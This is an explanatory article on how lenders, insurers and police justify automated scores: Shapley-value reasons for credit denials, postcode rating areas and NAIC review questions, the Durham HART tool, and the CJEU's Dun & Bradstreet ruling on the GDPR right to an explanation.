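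The bank first groups related inputs into factors that an applicant can understand. For example, three measures of late payment become "missed payments". It then chooses a reference case that it would approve, divides the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score among the factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

### Dividing the difference

The scores here are log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of default, so a higher score is worse. When a model adds up separate effects, its score is simple to divide among the inputs. If each credit inquiry adds 0.5, three inquiries add 1.5 to an applicant's score compared with a reference case with none.

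The difficulty starts when the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose an applicant has a short credit history and uses most of their credit limit (high utilisation).

| Credit history | Utilisation | Log-odds above the reference case |
|---|---|---|
| As in the reference case | As in the reference case | 0 |
| The applicant's | As in the reference case | 1 |
| As in the reference case | The applicant's | 2 |
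| The applicant's | The applicant's | 5 |

If the bank switches history to the applicant's value first, history adds 1 and utilisation adds the remaining 4. In the other order, utilisation adds 2 and history adds 3. Each input's Shapley value is its average over both orders, which is 2 for history and 3 for utilisation.

Lloyd Shapley devised this rule in 1953 to divide the gains of a game among cooperating players. With K factors, the share of factor k is

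φ_k = Σ_S [|S|! (K − |S| − 1)! ÷ K!] × [v(S with k) − v(S)],

where S runs over all sets of factors that leave out k, and v(S) is the score of a record with the applicant's values for the factors in S and the reference case's values for the rest. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before k. The shares always add up to the whole difference, and a factor that never changes the score gets nothing. The calculation needs 2^K scores, which is 32 for five factors and about a million for 20.

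Nair and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on 50,000 simulated credit card customers. Their model was a neural network with ten inputs, six of them constrained to be monotone, and the imaginary bank declined anyone with a predicted default risk above 25%. The reference case was at the 75th percentile of every input, with the inputs coded so that its risk was low.

| Factor | Share for an applicant with a 29% risk | Share for an applicant with an 86% risk |
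|---|---|---|
| Age of credit history | 59% | 30% |
| Credit inquiries | 36% | 0% |
| Missed payments | 0% | 76% |
| Balances | 4% | −6% |
| Utilisation | 1% | 0% |

The first applicant's notice would list credit age and inquiries, and the second's would list missed payments and credit age. The negative share means balances counted in the second applicant's favour.

### Which approved applicant?

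The reference case in this demonstration has a default risk of 1.6%. On the log-odds scale, the first applicant's risk is 3.24 above that but only 0.22 above the bank's cut-off. About 93% of the difference that the procedure divides is therefore the gap between an excellent applicant and a barely acceptable one, which has little to do with the refusal. Inquiries account for about 1.2 of the 3.24, so fixing them alone would probably have been enough for approval.

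Nair and colleagues leave the choice of reference case open. They say banks commonly use values close to the best possible, and suggest that medians are more reasonable. The most helpful reference case for an applicant may be the closest point at which the bank would approve them, but that point differs from person to person and depends on an estimated boundary between approval and denial.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, by Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), examines what would justify choosing one reference case over another. Three considerations favour a case close to the cut-off. A denial notice explains why the bank refused an applicant instead of approving them, which calls for a comparison with the standard for approval. One of the example methods in the official interpretation of Regulation B uses applicants at or slightly above the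 passing score. Applicants also learn more about where they fell short from a comparison with someone who barely passed.

This still leaves the bank a lot of freedom. Agus Sudjianto, who co-wrote the Wells Fargo paper, returned to the question with Denis Burakov in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026). They simulated credit files, trained a model made of decision trees and declined the riskiest 20% of applicants. They then compared each declined applicant with 50 who had only just passed. In one version they chose the 50 at random, and in the other they chose those the model's trees treated as most similar to the applicant.

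Switching the comparison group changed the main reason for the denial for 32% of applicants, while replacing the trained model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7%. The choice of comparison group mattered much more than the model's errors.

One applicant had an account more than 90 days late and was using 53% of their credit limit.

| Factor | Against random applicants who just passed | Against similar applicants who just passed |
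|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Age of credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total difference, including other factors | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random group also used 53% of their limits on average, so card debt did not set the applicant apart. Everyone in the similar group had missed payments too, but they used only 27% of their limits. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large. Each ranking is correct for its comparison group, so the choice of group determines whether the applicant learns about the missed payments or the card debt.

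The random group seems the better default for a notice. It is closer to the method in the official interpretation, and it holds every applicant to the same standard. A group of similar applicants can hide a serious problem because they all share it.

The 0.40 for file age is also odd, because this applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. In the simulation, a young file lowers the risk for people with high utilisation, so an old file counts against them. A notice listing "length of credit history" would be accurate but would confuse the applicant.

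### Reasons that act together

In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, the largest shares are not the most useful reasons. A short history and high utilisation add 4 to an applicant's log-odds, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Shapley value | Improvement if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
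| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries, but correcting either the history or the utilisation would help the applicant more than correcting either named factor. If the credit bureau had recorded the utilisation wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. For an applicant who is 3.5 above the cut-off, that error alone would have caused the denial.

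Ranking factors by how much correcting each one alone would help does not always work. Suppose instead that the penalty of 4 applies if the history is short or the utilisation is high, and the applicant has both problems. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking would give both factors zero and leave the largest penalty off the notice. Shapley values would still give each factor 2.

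Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law does not settle which ranking is right. Dividing a joint effect among the factors avoids counting it twice, which matters if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest share of responsibility. But a bank doesn't have to report shares in the notice. The notice is meant to help applicants find errors and improve, which favours listing factors whose correction would make a large difference.

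In this example, a notice with four reasons would avoid the problem by listing every factor. When there are more factors than the notice has room for, a bank could calculate both rankings and look closely at any factor that is high in one and missing from the other. It could also name the combination. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), an overview by a US non-profit research organisation, discusses a model in which late mortgage payments are a much worse sign when the mortgage is large. Naming both facts would be more precise, but borrowers might conclude that they should pay down the mortgage first, even if that made them late on other loans.

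### Inputs that carry the same information

Overlapping inputs can also change which reason ranks first. Suppose a credit file records missed payments in two inputs that are always equal. One model assigns an effect of 3 to the first input and none to the second, and another assigns 1.5 to each. Both models give every real applicant the same score. But if inquiries have an effect of 2.5, missed payments are the main reason under the first model, while both missed-payment inputs rank below inquiries under the second.

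The Shapley values differ because their calculation also uses made-up records that combine the applicant's value for one of the two inputs with the reference case's value for the other. Nair and colleagues warn that a model can be unreliable on such records, and recommend treating closely related inputs as one factor. In the example, this gives missed payments a share of 3 under both models.

Grouping can also prevent impossible records. A card's utilisation is its balance divided by its limit, so replacing only one of the three produces a record that no applicant could have. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore always replace all three together. This makes the reason less specific, because a large share for "revolving credit" doesn't show whether it came from the balance or the limit.

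Mixtures of different groups can still be implausible, and their procedure does not check for this. But they knew the true risk formula, so they could measure the model's accuracy on the mixed records. The typical error was 0.24 to 0.27 on the log-odds scale, about the same as for real declined applicants. This is reassuring for a simulation with six groups, but a real bank could not measure this error because it does not know the true formula.

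### Three measures that disagree

After a bank chooses its reasons, it still has to check them. Shanklin and colleagues compare three common measures of faithfulness for a score s that supports the decision. In these measures, "removing" an input means setting it to a baseline value.

Infidelity measures how well the attributions predict changes in the score. For a change I to the inputs x, it is the average of

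(φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²,

where φ is the list of attributions. Lower is better. The other two measures look only at the inputs that the explanation names. Sufficiency is the drop in the score when the model keeps only those inputs. A small drop is good because it means that they are enough to support the decision. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the model loses those inputs, and here a large drop is good.

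In their example, a model with four inputs, A to D, gives a score of 20. Removing A alone lowers the score by 12, B alone by 3, C alone by 2 and D alone by 1. Each of three explanations lists the two inputs with its largest attributions.

| Attributions to A, B, C and D | Named inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
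| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is the best by one measure, and any two of the measures rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. This happens because the inputs interact. Removing only A changes the score a lot, but keeping only A and B gives a score of just 1. Even so, adding an input never lowers the model's score.

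Shanklin and colleagues do not think only one of these measures is correct. An explanation that names A and B could mean that the decision depended on them or that they were enough to produce it, and "faithful" could describe either claim. The researchers rewrite eight published measures in a common form and find that the measures differ in which altered records they use, which results count in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results.

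They also rewrite the Wells Fargo procedure as a measure of this kind. For notices of a fixed length, picking the factors with the largest Shapley values is the same as maximising a correlation. The bank replaces various sets of factors with the reference case's values, and the correlation is high if the score tends to fall more when the set contains more of the factors named in the notice. Sets with very few or nearly all of the factors get the most weight. A bank can't use this correlation as independent evidence for its notices, because the procedure already maximises it.

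Comprehensiveness seems closest to what an applicant reading a denial notice would understand by "principal reasons", which is that the score would have been much better without these problems. Shanklin and colleagues leave this choice to future work.

### What the shares can't show, and who chooses them

Applicants may also read a notice as advice on what to change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that a large class of attribution methods can be no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to a change in an input. The theorem applies to sufficiently flexible models and to methods, such as Shapley values, whose attributions add up to the difference being explained and combine linearly across models.

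The problem arises even when debt is a model's only input. Suppose an applicant owes $10,000, the reference case owes $2,000, and their scores differ by 3. Debt's Shapley value is then 3, whatever happens to the risk between those two amounts. In one model, the risk may fall steadily as debt falls, while in another it rises until debt is down to $8,000 and then falls. Paying off $2,000 would therefore help the applicant under the first model but hurt them under the second.

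There are good replies to this. A monotone constraint rules out the second model. The bank can also run the model with a debt of $8,000, and Bilodeau and colleagues themselves recommend such direct tests once someone has stated a specific question. And the result undermines using a share to predict what happens elsewhere, but not using it to describe the difference between two records.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues raise a different objection in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). A bank and a refused applicant have opposing interests, and the bank chooses the method, the reference case and the settings. If several explanations are defensible, it can pick the one hardest to contest. Sudjianto and Burakov's result suggests that the bank has considerable choice, since changing only the comparison group gave almost a third of applicants a different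 main reason.

A bank can answer part of this objection by fixing the whole procedure in advance, as with its list of payment groups. Shanklin and colleagues recommend publishing and justifying the choices behind an evaluation so that others can challenge them. A fixed procedure prevents the bank from choosing a convenient reason case by case, but the bank could still adopt a general rule that rarely produces embarrassing reasons. To detect that, a regulator would need access to the model and would have to compare the notices that several reasonable rules would produce.

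### A test on 3,000 rejected applicants

Researchers can compare explanation tools even when nobody knows the true reasons. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study for FinRegLab, did so with real US credit bureau data. Its models predicted default among people who had applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. Two simple models used 44 inputs, and two complex ones, XGBoost and a larger neural network, used 652. The complex models were more accurate, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.86 against 0.82 and 0.80. Some participating companies added their own models.

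The team selected 3,000 applicants whose predicted default risk was above 10% and treated them as rejected. For every rejection, five companies and four open-source tools each identified four inputs as the drivers. Most used SHAP, a software package that approximates Shapley values, and the others used LIME.

Two tests measured how well the four inputs explained a rejection. One found the real applicant most similar to the rejected one on those inputs and checked whether the model would accept that person. If it often accepted such applicants, something other than the four inputs must have caused the rejections. The other test changed the four inputs, in a favourable direction where possible, and recalculated the risk. The table gives the averages for the complex models.

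| How the tool chose four inputs | Most similar applicant accepted | Rejected applicant approved after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Largest unfavourable SHAP values | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

The SHAP tools in the first row clearly identified inputs connected with the rejections. In every comparison, changing the four inputs they identified also lowered the predicted risk more than changing the four inputs most closely correlated with them. LIME did barely better than chance, and changing the inputs it identified raised the predicted risk slightly on average. Nair and colleagues had given a reason to expect poor results from LIME. Its simple model is fitted around a rejected applicant and may not hold as far away as the approved applicants.

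The results also depended on the details of the tool. Two SHAP tools ranked inputs by the size of their effect, regardless of direction, so they could list an input that had helped the applicant as a reason for denial. For one of these tools, the model accepted 24% of the most similar applicants. The tools' results differed less on the simple models.

Changing the four inputs picked by even the best tool reversed only 15% of the rejections. This is partly because many applicants were far above the cut-off and each of the 652 inputs has a small effect. The two tests also gave different results because people who match on four inputs tend to match on dozens of related ones, whereas the second test changes the four and leaves the related ones as they were. The four inputs are therefore good markers of a wider problem, such as a history of missed payments, but changing only them does not remove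 that problem.

The tests resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and the same explanations did well on one and modestly on the other. A bank's notices would look much better if it reported only the stronger result than if it reported only the weaker one.

The better tools often identified different inputs for the same applicant, but here too, most of the disagreement disappeared when Blattner and colleagues grouped related inputs, such as payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. They also asked companies for changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. On the complex models, this usually took either many changes or unrealistically large ones.

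The study found that some tools can identify relevant inputs even in a model with hundreds of them. It could not test the step from inputs to the wording of a notice, because the credit bureau required the team to hide many of the inputs' names. It also compared the tools only with each other and with simple benchmarks. FinRegLab adds that such tools cannot directly identify interactions or the features that a model constructs internally. An embedding consists of such features.

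### From a credit file to a purchase history

A bank could still apply the Wells Fargo procedure to a model like nuFormer, which scores customers partly from an embedding of their transactions. Computing Shapley values requires only the model's scores for altered records, so the bank doesn't have to interpret the embedding.

The bank would have to group the transactions, because dividing the score exactly among 150 of them would mean scoring 2^150 combinations, a number with 46 digits. Eight groups would need only 256. Related transactions should be in the same group, as with a card's balance and limit, so a cash advance belongs with its fee and a loan with its repayments. Separating a purchase from its refund would make the customer look as if they had spent money they got back. Any named variable calculated from these transactions has to change with them.

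Some reasons are not groups of transactions. Irregular income, for example, depends on when deposits arrive. To treat it as a factor, the bank could move the applicant's deposits to regular dates and keep the amounts the same. A separate factor could then cover the amounts, so the same deposit would contribute to two reasons.

The reference case is harder to choose, because a purchase history has no 75th percentile the way each of ten named inputs does. The average embedding of approved customers won't work because it may not match any possible history, and the bank couldn't use it to replace only an applicant's cash advances. The bank needs the histories of real customers who narrowly passed, and preferably many of them, since any one person has habits unrelated to credit. With 50 such customers and eight groups, explaining one denial takes up to 12,800 runs of the model.

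Removing a group of transactions also changes the rest of the record. Suppose the model reads a customer's latest 150 transactions and the bank deletes 12 cash advances. If 12 older transactions take their place, the change in the score reflects both the loss of the advances and the addition of the older transactions. If nothing takes their place, the model reads only 138 transactions, fewer than it normally would for such an active customer.

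Most of the altered histories were not in the model's training data. A customer might receive one person's salary and pay another person's rent, or spend for months with no income. If the bank uses Shapley values to divide a difference of 6 between cash advances and irregular income, the split depends on the model's scores for all these histories.

| History | Correct score | Score if the model misjudges one mixture |
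|---|---|---|
| Reference customer | 0 | 0 |
| Reference customer with the applicant's cash advances | 1 | 4 |
| Reference customer with the applicant's irregular income | 2 | 2 |
| Applicant | 6 | 6 |
| **Share of cash advances** | **2.5** | **4** |
| **Share of irregular income** | **3.5** | **2** |

The two real people have the same scores in both columns. The main reason changes because of one artificial customer, who has a steady salary but takes cash advances. If few real customers behave like this, the model had little opportunity to learn how risky such customers are.

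The bank could look for such cases. Nubank's transaction model first learns to predict the next token in a history, and at that stage it can also estimate how likely a whole history is. If a mixture is far less likely than real histories of the same length, the bank has little reason to trust its score. This check would identify doubtful mixtures but wouldn't give their correct scores.

The bank could also use fewer mixtures by removing each group just once. This requires only eight altered histories per denial instead of hundreds, and the result is easy to explain to the applicant. But this ranking misses a penalty when either of two problems is enough to trigger it.

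As in FinRegLab's test of similar applicants, the bank could also avoid artificial histories by comparing real customers, whose histories the model can score reliably. It would look for people whose histories resemble the applicant's except that they took no cash advances, and check whether the model approves them. If it usually does, cash advances are a plausible reason for the denial. However, people who never take cash advances probably differ in other ways too, such as having more savings or a steadier income, and the comparison can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the cash advances.

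## Rating areas in insurance, and what regulators ask insurers to show

Car and home insurers use clusters directly to set prices. They group postcodes into rating areas, also called territories or zones, and multiply each customer's premium by a factor for the area. The area therefore belongs in any explanation of the premium, whereas if a bank clusters nuFormer's embeddings after a decision, the clusters play no part in that decision. It is still hard to say which characteristics of the area raised the price.

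Insurers group postcodes into zones because a single company has few customers in most postcodes. Anderson (2003), in *Geographical Spatial Analysis in Personal Lines Territorial Ratemaking*, called area one of the main drivers of cost. At the time, UK car and home insurers typically used about 20 zones, though some used more than 100. A zone could include postcodes that were not next to each other.

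### From postcodes to price factors

The actuary Talvensaari describes one way to build rating areas, using claims for accidental breakage in home contents insurance. The insurer first predicts the number of claims from everything except place. Talvensaari uses a generalised linear model (GLM), a standard tool of insurance pricing, in which the effects multiply:

expected claims = base rate × factor for age × factor for apartment size × factor for type of contents.

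The insurer compares these predictions with the actual claims in each postcode and smooths the differences across neighbouring postcodes. It then groups the postcodes into areas and adds the areas to the model as a new variable.

Suppose a car insurer has customers in four postcodes. A and B are neighbours, and C and D are neighbours in another town.

| Postcode | Expected claims | Observed claims | Ratio | Smoothed ratio | Price factor |
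|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 132 | 1.32 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| B | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| C | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| D | 60 | 56 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

B looks safe, but it has so few customers that this could be luck. A postcode that really averages 20 claims will have 12 or fewer about 4% of the time. The insurer therefore gives the neighbour's claims half the weight of the postcode's own:

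smoothed ratio = (own observed + ½ × neighbour's observed) ÷ (own expected + ½ × neighbour's expected).

For B, this is (12 + 66) ÷ (20 + 50) = 1.11. K-means with two clusters then puts A with B and C with D. If the other factors stay the same, each area's price factor is its observed claims divided by its expected claims, which is 144 ÷ 120 = 1.20 for A and B, and 136 ÷ 160 = 0.85 for C and D. If claims cost the same everywhere, a driver whose other details give a $500 premium pays $600 in the first area and $425 in the second.

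Talvensaari calls this kind of pricing subjective, and the weight of ½ is a good example. With a weight of 0.1, B's smoothed ratio would be 0.84, and k-means would group B with C and D. The three postcodes would share a factor of 0.82, so the same driver in B would pay $411 instead of $600.

### What "area 7" leaves open

Suppose the insurer calls the area with A and B "area 7", and living there adds $100 to a $500 premium. "You live in area 7" is then a true and exact reason for the higher price. An actuary can also tell from the factor that claims in the area were 20% higher than expected. But neither the label nor the factor explains why claims were higher.

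The clustering used only the size of the unexplained difference, so two postcodes can end up in the same area even if one has a lot of car theft and the other has icy roads. A short decision tree on crime and weather figures could describe the areas, but its conditions might have nothing to do with the claims.

The difference also depends on what else is in the model. If drivers in postcode A cover more miles than average and the insurer adds mileage to the model, the expected claims there might rise from 100 to 120. With the same number of actual claims, the unexplained excess would fall from 32 to 12.

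An older method clusters postcodes by their claims costs without first removing the effects of other variables. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *A Model Based Approach to Personal Auto* (2021), a slide presentation, warns that territory then becomes a "catch-all for deficiencies in the rating plan". Fitting the other variables first reduces this, but the area factor still absorbs the effects of anything the model leaves out. A 2012 presentation to the society listed ease of explanation among the challenges of pricing by territory.

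Regulators dislike pricing by area when the relevant fact varies from one household to the next. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, to which the US state regulators belong, gives dog ownership as an example in the minutes of a July 2024 meeting (*Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force*, 2024), which say insurers should collect this information from each household. But if dog bites raise home insurance claims in a postcode and the model has no variable for dogs, the area factor raises premiums for every household there. A reviewer could miss this because the list of variables would not mention dogs.

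### How an area can stand in for race or income

People of the same race or with similar incomes often live near one another, so rating areas can reflect both even if the insurer records neither. For example, an insurer might have two areas with equal numbers of customers and factors of 1.20 and 0.85. If 80% of customers in the first area belong to an ethnic minority, compared with 20% in the second, the average factor is 1.13 for minority customers and 0.92 for everyone else. If all other details are the same, minority customers pay 23% more on average.

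This gap alone doesn't show that the area is a stand-in, or proxy, for race. The first area may have more dangerous junctions, which raise the risk for everyone who drives there. The area is a proxy to the extent that it predicts claims by identifying who lives there. For example, poorer customers might claim for small repairs that richer customers would pay for themselves. If the model has no variable for income, poorer postcodes will have more claims than it predicts, and k-means will tend to group them together. A wealthy resident there then pays the higher price too.

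An analyst could add income to the model as a test and check whether the area factors move towards 1. If they do, they were probably partly reflecting income. But if nearly all the poorer customers live near the dangerous junctions, the analyst can't use the data to separate the effect of income from that of the junctions.

### What state regulators ask for

Each US state regulates insurance prices itself, and state laws typically say that rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The NAIC white paper *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020) suggests questions that state reviewers can ask about a pricing model. It is guidance and doesn't change any state's law. It focuses on GLMs for car and home insurance and sorts its questions into four levels. Reviewers need level 1 information to begin a review, level 2 to continue with all but the most basic models,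 and levels 3 and 4 only if concerns remain.

One level 2 question covers techniques that replace many variables with a few, such as principal component analysis (PCA). PCA replaces correlated variables with uncorrelated weighted sums of them. The insurer should explain why it chose the technique, describe each step, list the variable names before and after the transformation, and explain how it used the result.

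The two lists of names can reveal inputs that a variable's own name doesn't suggest. Suppose an insurer's "urban index" is 0.7 × population density − 0.7 × average income, both in standard deviations from the mean. The name suggests only density, but the list shows that the index also includes income. The list doesn't give the weights, though. A postcode one standard deviation above average in density and one below in income scores 1.4, and so does a postcode two above in density with average income. To tell these cases apart, the reviewer also needs the formula and the input values. In another level 2 question, regulators ask for all the coefficients needed to calculate a prediction.

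For rating areas that come from unexplained claims, the same questions are less revealing. An insurer could answer them as follows.

| Information requested | Level | Possible answer for area 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of each variable, including geographic and proxy variables | 1 | A group of postcodes with similar unexplained claims |
| Transformations and groupings of the data | 1 | Smoothing with neighbours, then k-means |
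| Names before and after the transformation | 2 | Before: postcode, expected claims, observed claims. After: rating area |
| Judgement behind the choice of technique | 3 | A weight of ½ gave the most stable areas |
| Rational explanation of each predictor's effect | 3 | Traffic is heavier there |

All these answers could be true and still not show what raised the claims. Heavier traffic is a plausible cause, but the insurer would have to add traffic figures to the model to see how much of the difference they explain. The NAIC wants more than a correlation but says that proving causation is "neither practical nor expected". That standard is reasonable for an ordinary variable such as the age of a car. It is a weaker safeguard for an area, because almost any area has some feature that could explain its claims.

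NAIC staff also review models for states that request it. NAIC's (2025) draft manual for these reviews includes clustering among the techniques that insurers should describe. For GLMs and tree-based models, it calls for a sample calculation for each engineered variable, from the original values to the final one. It also lists the rational explanation for each variable as essential, whereas the white paper had put that question at level 3. A sample calculation would be particularly useful for postcode B, because it would show how a ratio of 0.60 became a price factor of 1.20.

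The draft checklist for neural networks calls for Shapley plots, explanations of the ten worst scores, and information on how consumers can appeal the model's decisions. Unlike the other checklists, it does not include a data dictionary or a rational explanation for each variable. In comments on the draft, an insurers' trade association argued that the "factors" in a neural network may mean even less to regulators than those in a decision tree. The task force adopted the manual with revised checklists in November 2025, according to NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force Virtual Meeting* (2025).

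Participants at the same meeting discussed insurers that treat "unknown" as a risk category. Pennsylvania's representative described a filing in which a data vendor had no score for 45% of policies, and another in which the rate for an "unknown" territory was more than 1,000% above the known rate. The state raised the second problem three times before the insurer removed it. Customers in such a category may have nothing in common except a misspelled name or a vendor's system failure. Pennsylvania's representative suggested that insurers don't need to act if very few customers are affected, and that a variable is not valid for pricing if the share is high. For shares in between, insurers should ask customers for the missing information or tell them what was missing. Missouri's representative thought the task force didn't need to take further action.

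States also have their own filing requirements. The Arizona Department of Insurance and Financial Institutions' *Predictive Modeling Checklist* applies when an insurer introduces or changes a predictive model, including GLMs and random forests. Washington State's Administrative Code (*WAC 284-24A-050*) requires a multivariate analysis to evaluate territory together with the other rating factors if the insurer uses territory and has enough data. The insurer must also give a general description of the model. Evaluating the factors together avoids attributing the effects of other factors in the analysis to territory, but it can't correct for a factor that is missing.

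The guidance is least definite about proxies. The white paper asks what insurers did to check that outside data has no obvious correlation with protected classes, such as race, but it leaves guidance on identifying proxies and disparate impact to later work. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), a trade group, still objected to the draft white paper. Its *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking* argued that tests for proxies and disparate impact had no basis in the applicable law. The 2025 draft manual says that NAIC staff do not separately analyse correlations with unlawful characteristics, so a state that wants this analysis has to arrange it another way. NAIC's *2026 Proposed Charges* (2025) would have the task force discuss oversight of AI in pricing with two other NAIC groups.

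### The reviewer and the customer

A reviewer can examine the whole pricing model before any customer pays the new price. They can compare maps made with different smoothing weights, ask for the rejected variables and send the insurer further questions. This is a good way to find faults that affect many people. But the reviewer approves the system of areas as a whole, and a system that predicts claims well on average can still price one small postcode badly.

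The customer gets a price, and perhaps the name of the area, after the insurer has made these choices. They can check that the insurer has the right postcode, but they can't check the claims of thousands of neighbours. The counterfactual that they would pay $425 in postcode C is of little use unless they are willing to move. By contrast, a refused borrower who receives accurate reasons may find a debt to repay or an error to correct.

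In its white paper, NAIC tells reviewers to obtain enough information to explain price changes to individual customers, and to consider how customers can verify their data and correct errors. But much of the material behind the explanation may be confidential. Only regulators can see NAIC's reports, and the insurer Allstate asked to see the reports on its models.

An insurer could give a much better explanation without disclosing the whole model. It could tell customers in B: "Claims in your postcode were 40% below what we expected, but we have few customers there, so we also used claims from the postcode next door, which were 32% above." This describes the actual calculation and, unlike "area 7", gives customers a specific choice to challenge.

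### Neighbourhood segments with names: the Durham police tool

Other clusters of places have names instead of numbers. A geodemographic segmentation groups neighbourhoods by the characteristics of their residents, so its inputs are easier to list than those of an area built from unexplained claims. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, used one in its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which classified arrested people as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Oswald, Grace and colleagues describe HART in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment Policing Models* as one of the first algorithmic models that a UK police force put into operation.

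The segmentation was Mosaic, from the credit reference company Experian. *Police use Experian Marketing Data for AI Custody Decisions* (2018), an investigation by the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch, reported that Mosaic had 66 categories, with names such as "Disconnected Youth", "Asian Heritage" and "Dependent Greys". The group called these stereotypes. A category that describes a postcode well may still be wrong about the person under arrest, since a 70-year-old can live in a "Disconnected Youth" postcode. Experian replied, in the BBC's *Durham police criticised over 'crude' profiling*, that the data came largely from surveys and public sources and that it tried to avoid stereotyping in its descriptions.

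Critics also warned of a feedback loop. Big Brother Watch's *A Closer Look at Experian Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* quotes a paper on HART that describes a possible mechanism. If police focus more on postcodes that the model rates as risky, they make more arrests there, and those arrests become training data for the next version. Car insurance differs because higher prices in a postcode don't directly produce more recorded accidents there.

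Big Brother Watch (2019) says Durham stopped using Mosaic less than three weeks after the 2018 investigation, and credits its own campaign. But the paper on HART had already mentioned a plan to remove one of the tool's two postcode variables, without specifying which. A news article, *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions*, reports that the police changed the tool amid concerns that it discriminated against people from poorer areas. The campaign may therefore have sped up a change that was already under way. HART remained in use, and assessed more than 12,000 people between 2016 and 2021, according to Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*.

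Experian later gave some of its categories less offensive names. If a model receives each category as a code, renaming the categories doesn't change its predictions. Renaming can also make a proxy harder to find, because a reviewer who sees a name like "Asian Heritage" knows what to investigate.

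## An Austrian credit score and the right to an explanation in EU law

Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, scored people using socio-demographic data, the same broad kind of data that goes into neighbourhood segments such as Mosaic. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the courts call CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her creditworthiness as too low. CK wanted to know how the company had reached that result. Her case led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what a person in her position can demand.

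CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it or the person has consented, that person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

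### What the company told CK

Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. This explains very little. If age and address each count for half, a person with 90 points for age and 10 for address gets the same score as a person with 10 for age and 90 for address, and both would receive the same explanation. The disclosed score also seemed to contradict the refusal. According to the Vienna court that later heard the case, it showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had found that CK could not afford €10 a month.

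The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose more. The company appealed, citing a trade secret, and lost in 2019. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the company had already done enough, although it had told CK nothing new. CK challenged this decision in the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to work out exactly what the company had to disclose to her and appointed an expert.

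The expert wanted CK to receive the personal data behind each factor (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The company would also have to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether it had applied the rule consistently.

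For a scorecard, this would let CK recalculate her own score. It would work much less well for a neural network like nuFormer.

### When a score counts as a decision

The Court paused CK's case in December 2022 until it had ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA scored them. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. If so, neither company would have had to explain much, because SCHUFA had decided nothing and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

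In December 2023 the Court rejected this argument. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The duty to explain can therefore fall on the company that calculated the score.

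By the same logic, a cluster label could count as a decision if a vendor assigns customers to clusters and lenders refuse nearly everyone in one of them. An embedding is a harder case. Suppose a vendor sells lenders a list of 1,024 numbers for each customer, and each lender trains its own small network to turn them into a score. The numbers don't rate the customer until the lender's network scores them, so the lender probably makes the decision. But the lender can't trace the score back to the customer's payments without the vendor's model. This would reopen the gap that the SCHUFA ruling closed, unless the lender's contract gives it enough access to that model to explain the score.

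### The procedure and principles actually applied

The Court of Justice held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated system worked and what result it produced. The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form. The explanation must allow her to understand which of her personal data the company used.

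The Court reached this conclusion because the information is meant to help people contest decisions, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for them. Unlike the US rule on principal reasons, the judgment includes no guidance on how many reasons to give or how to select them.

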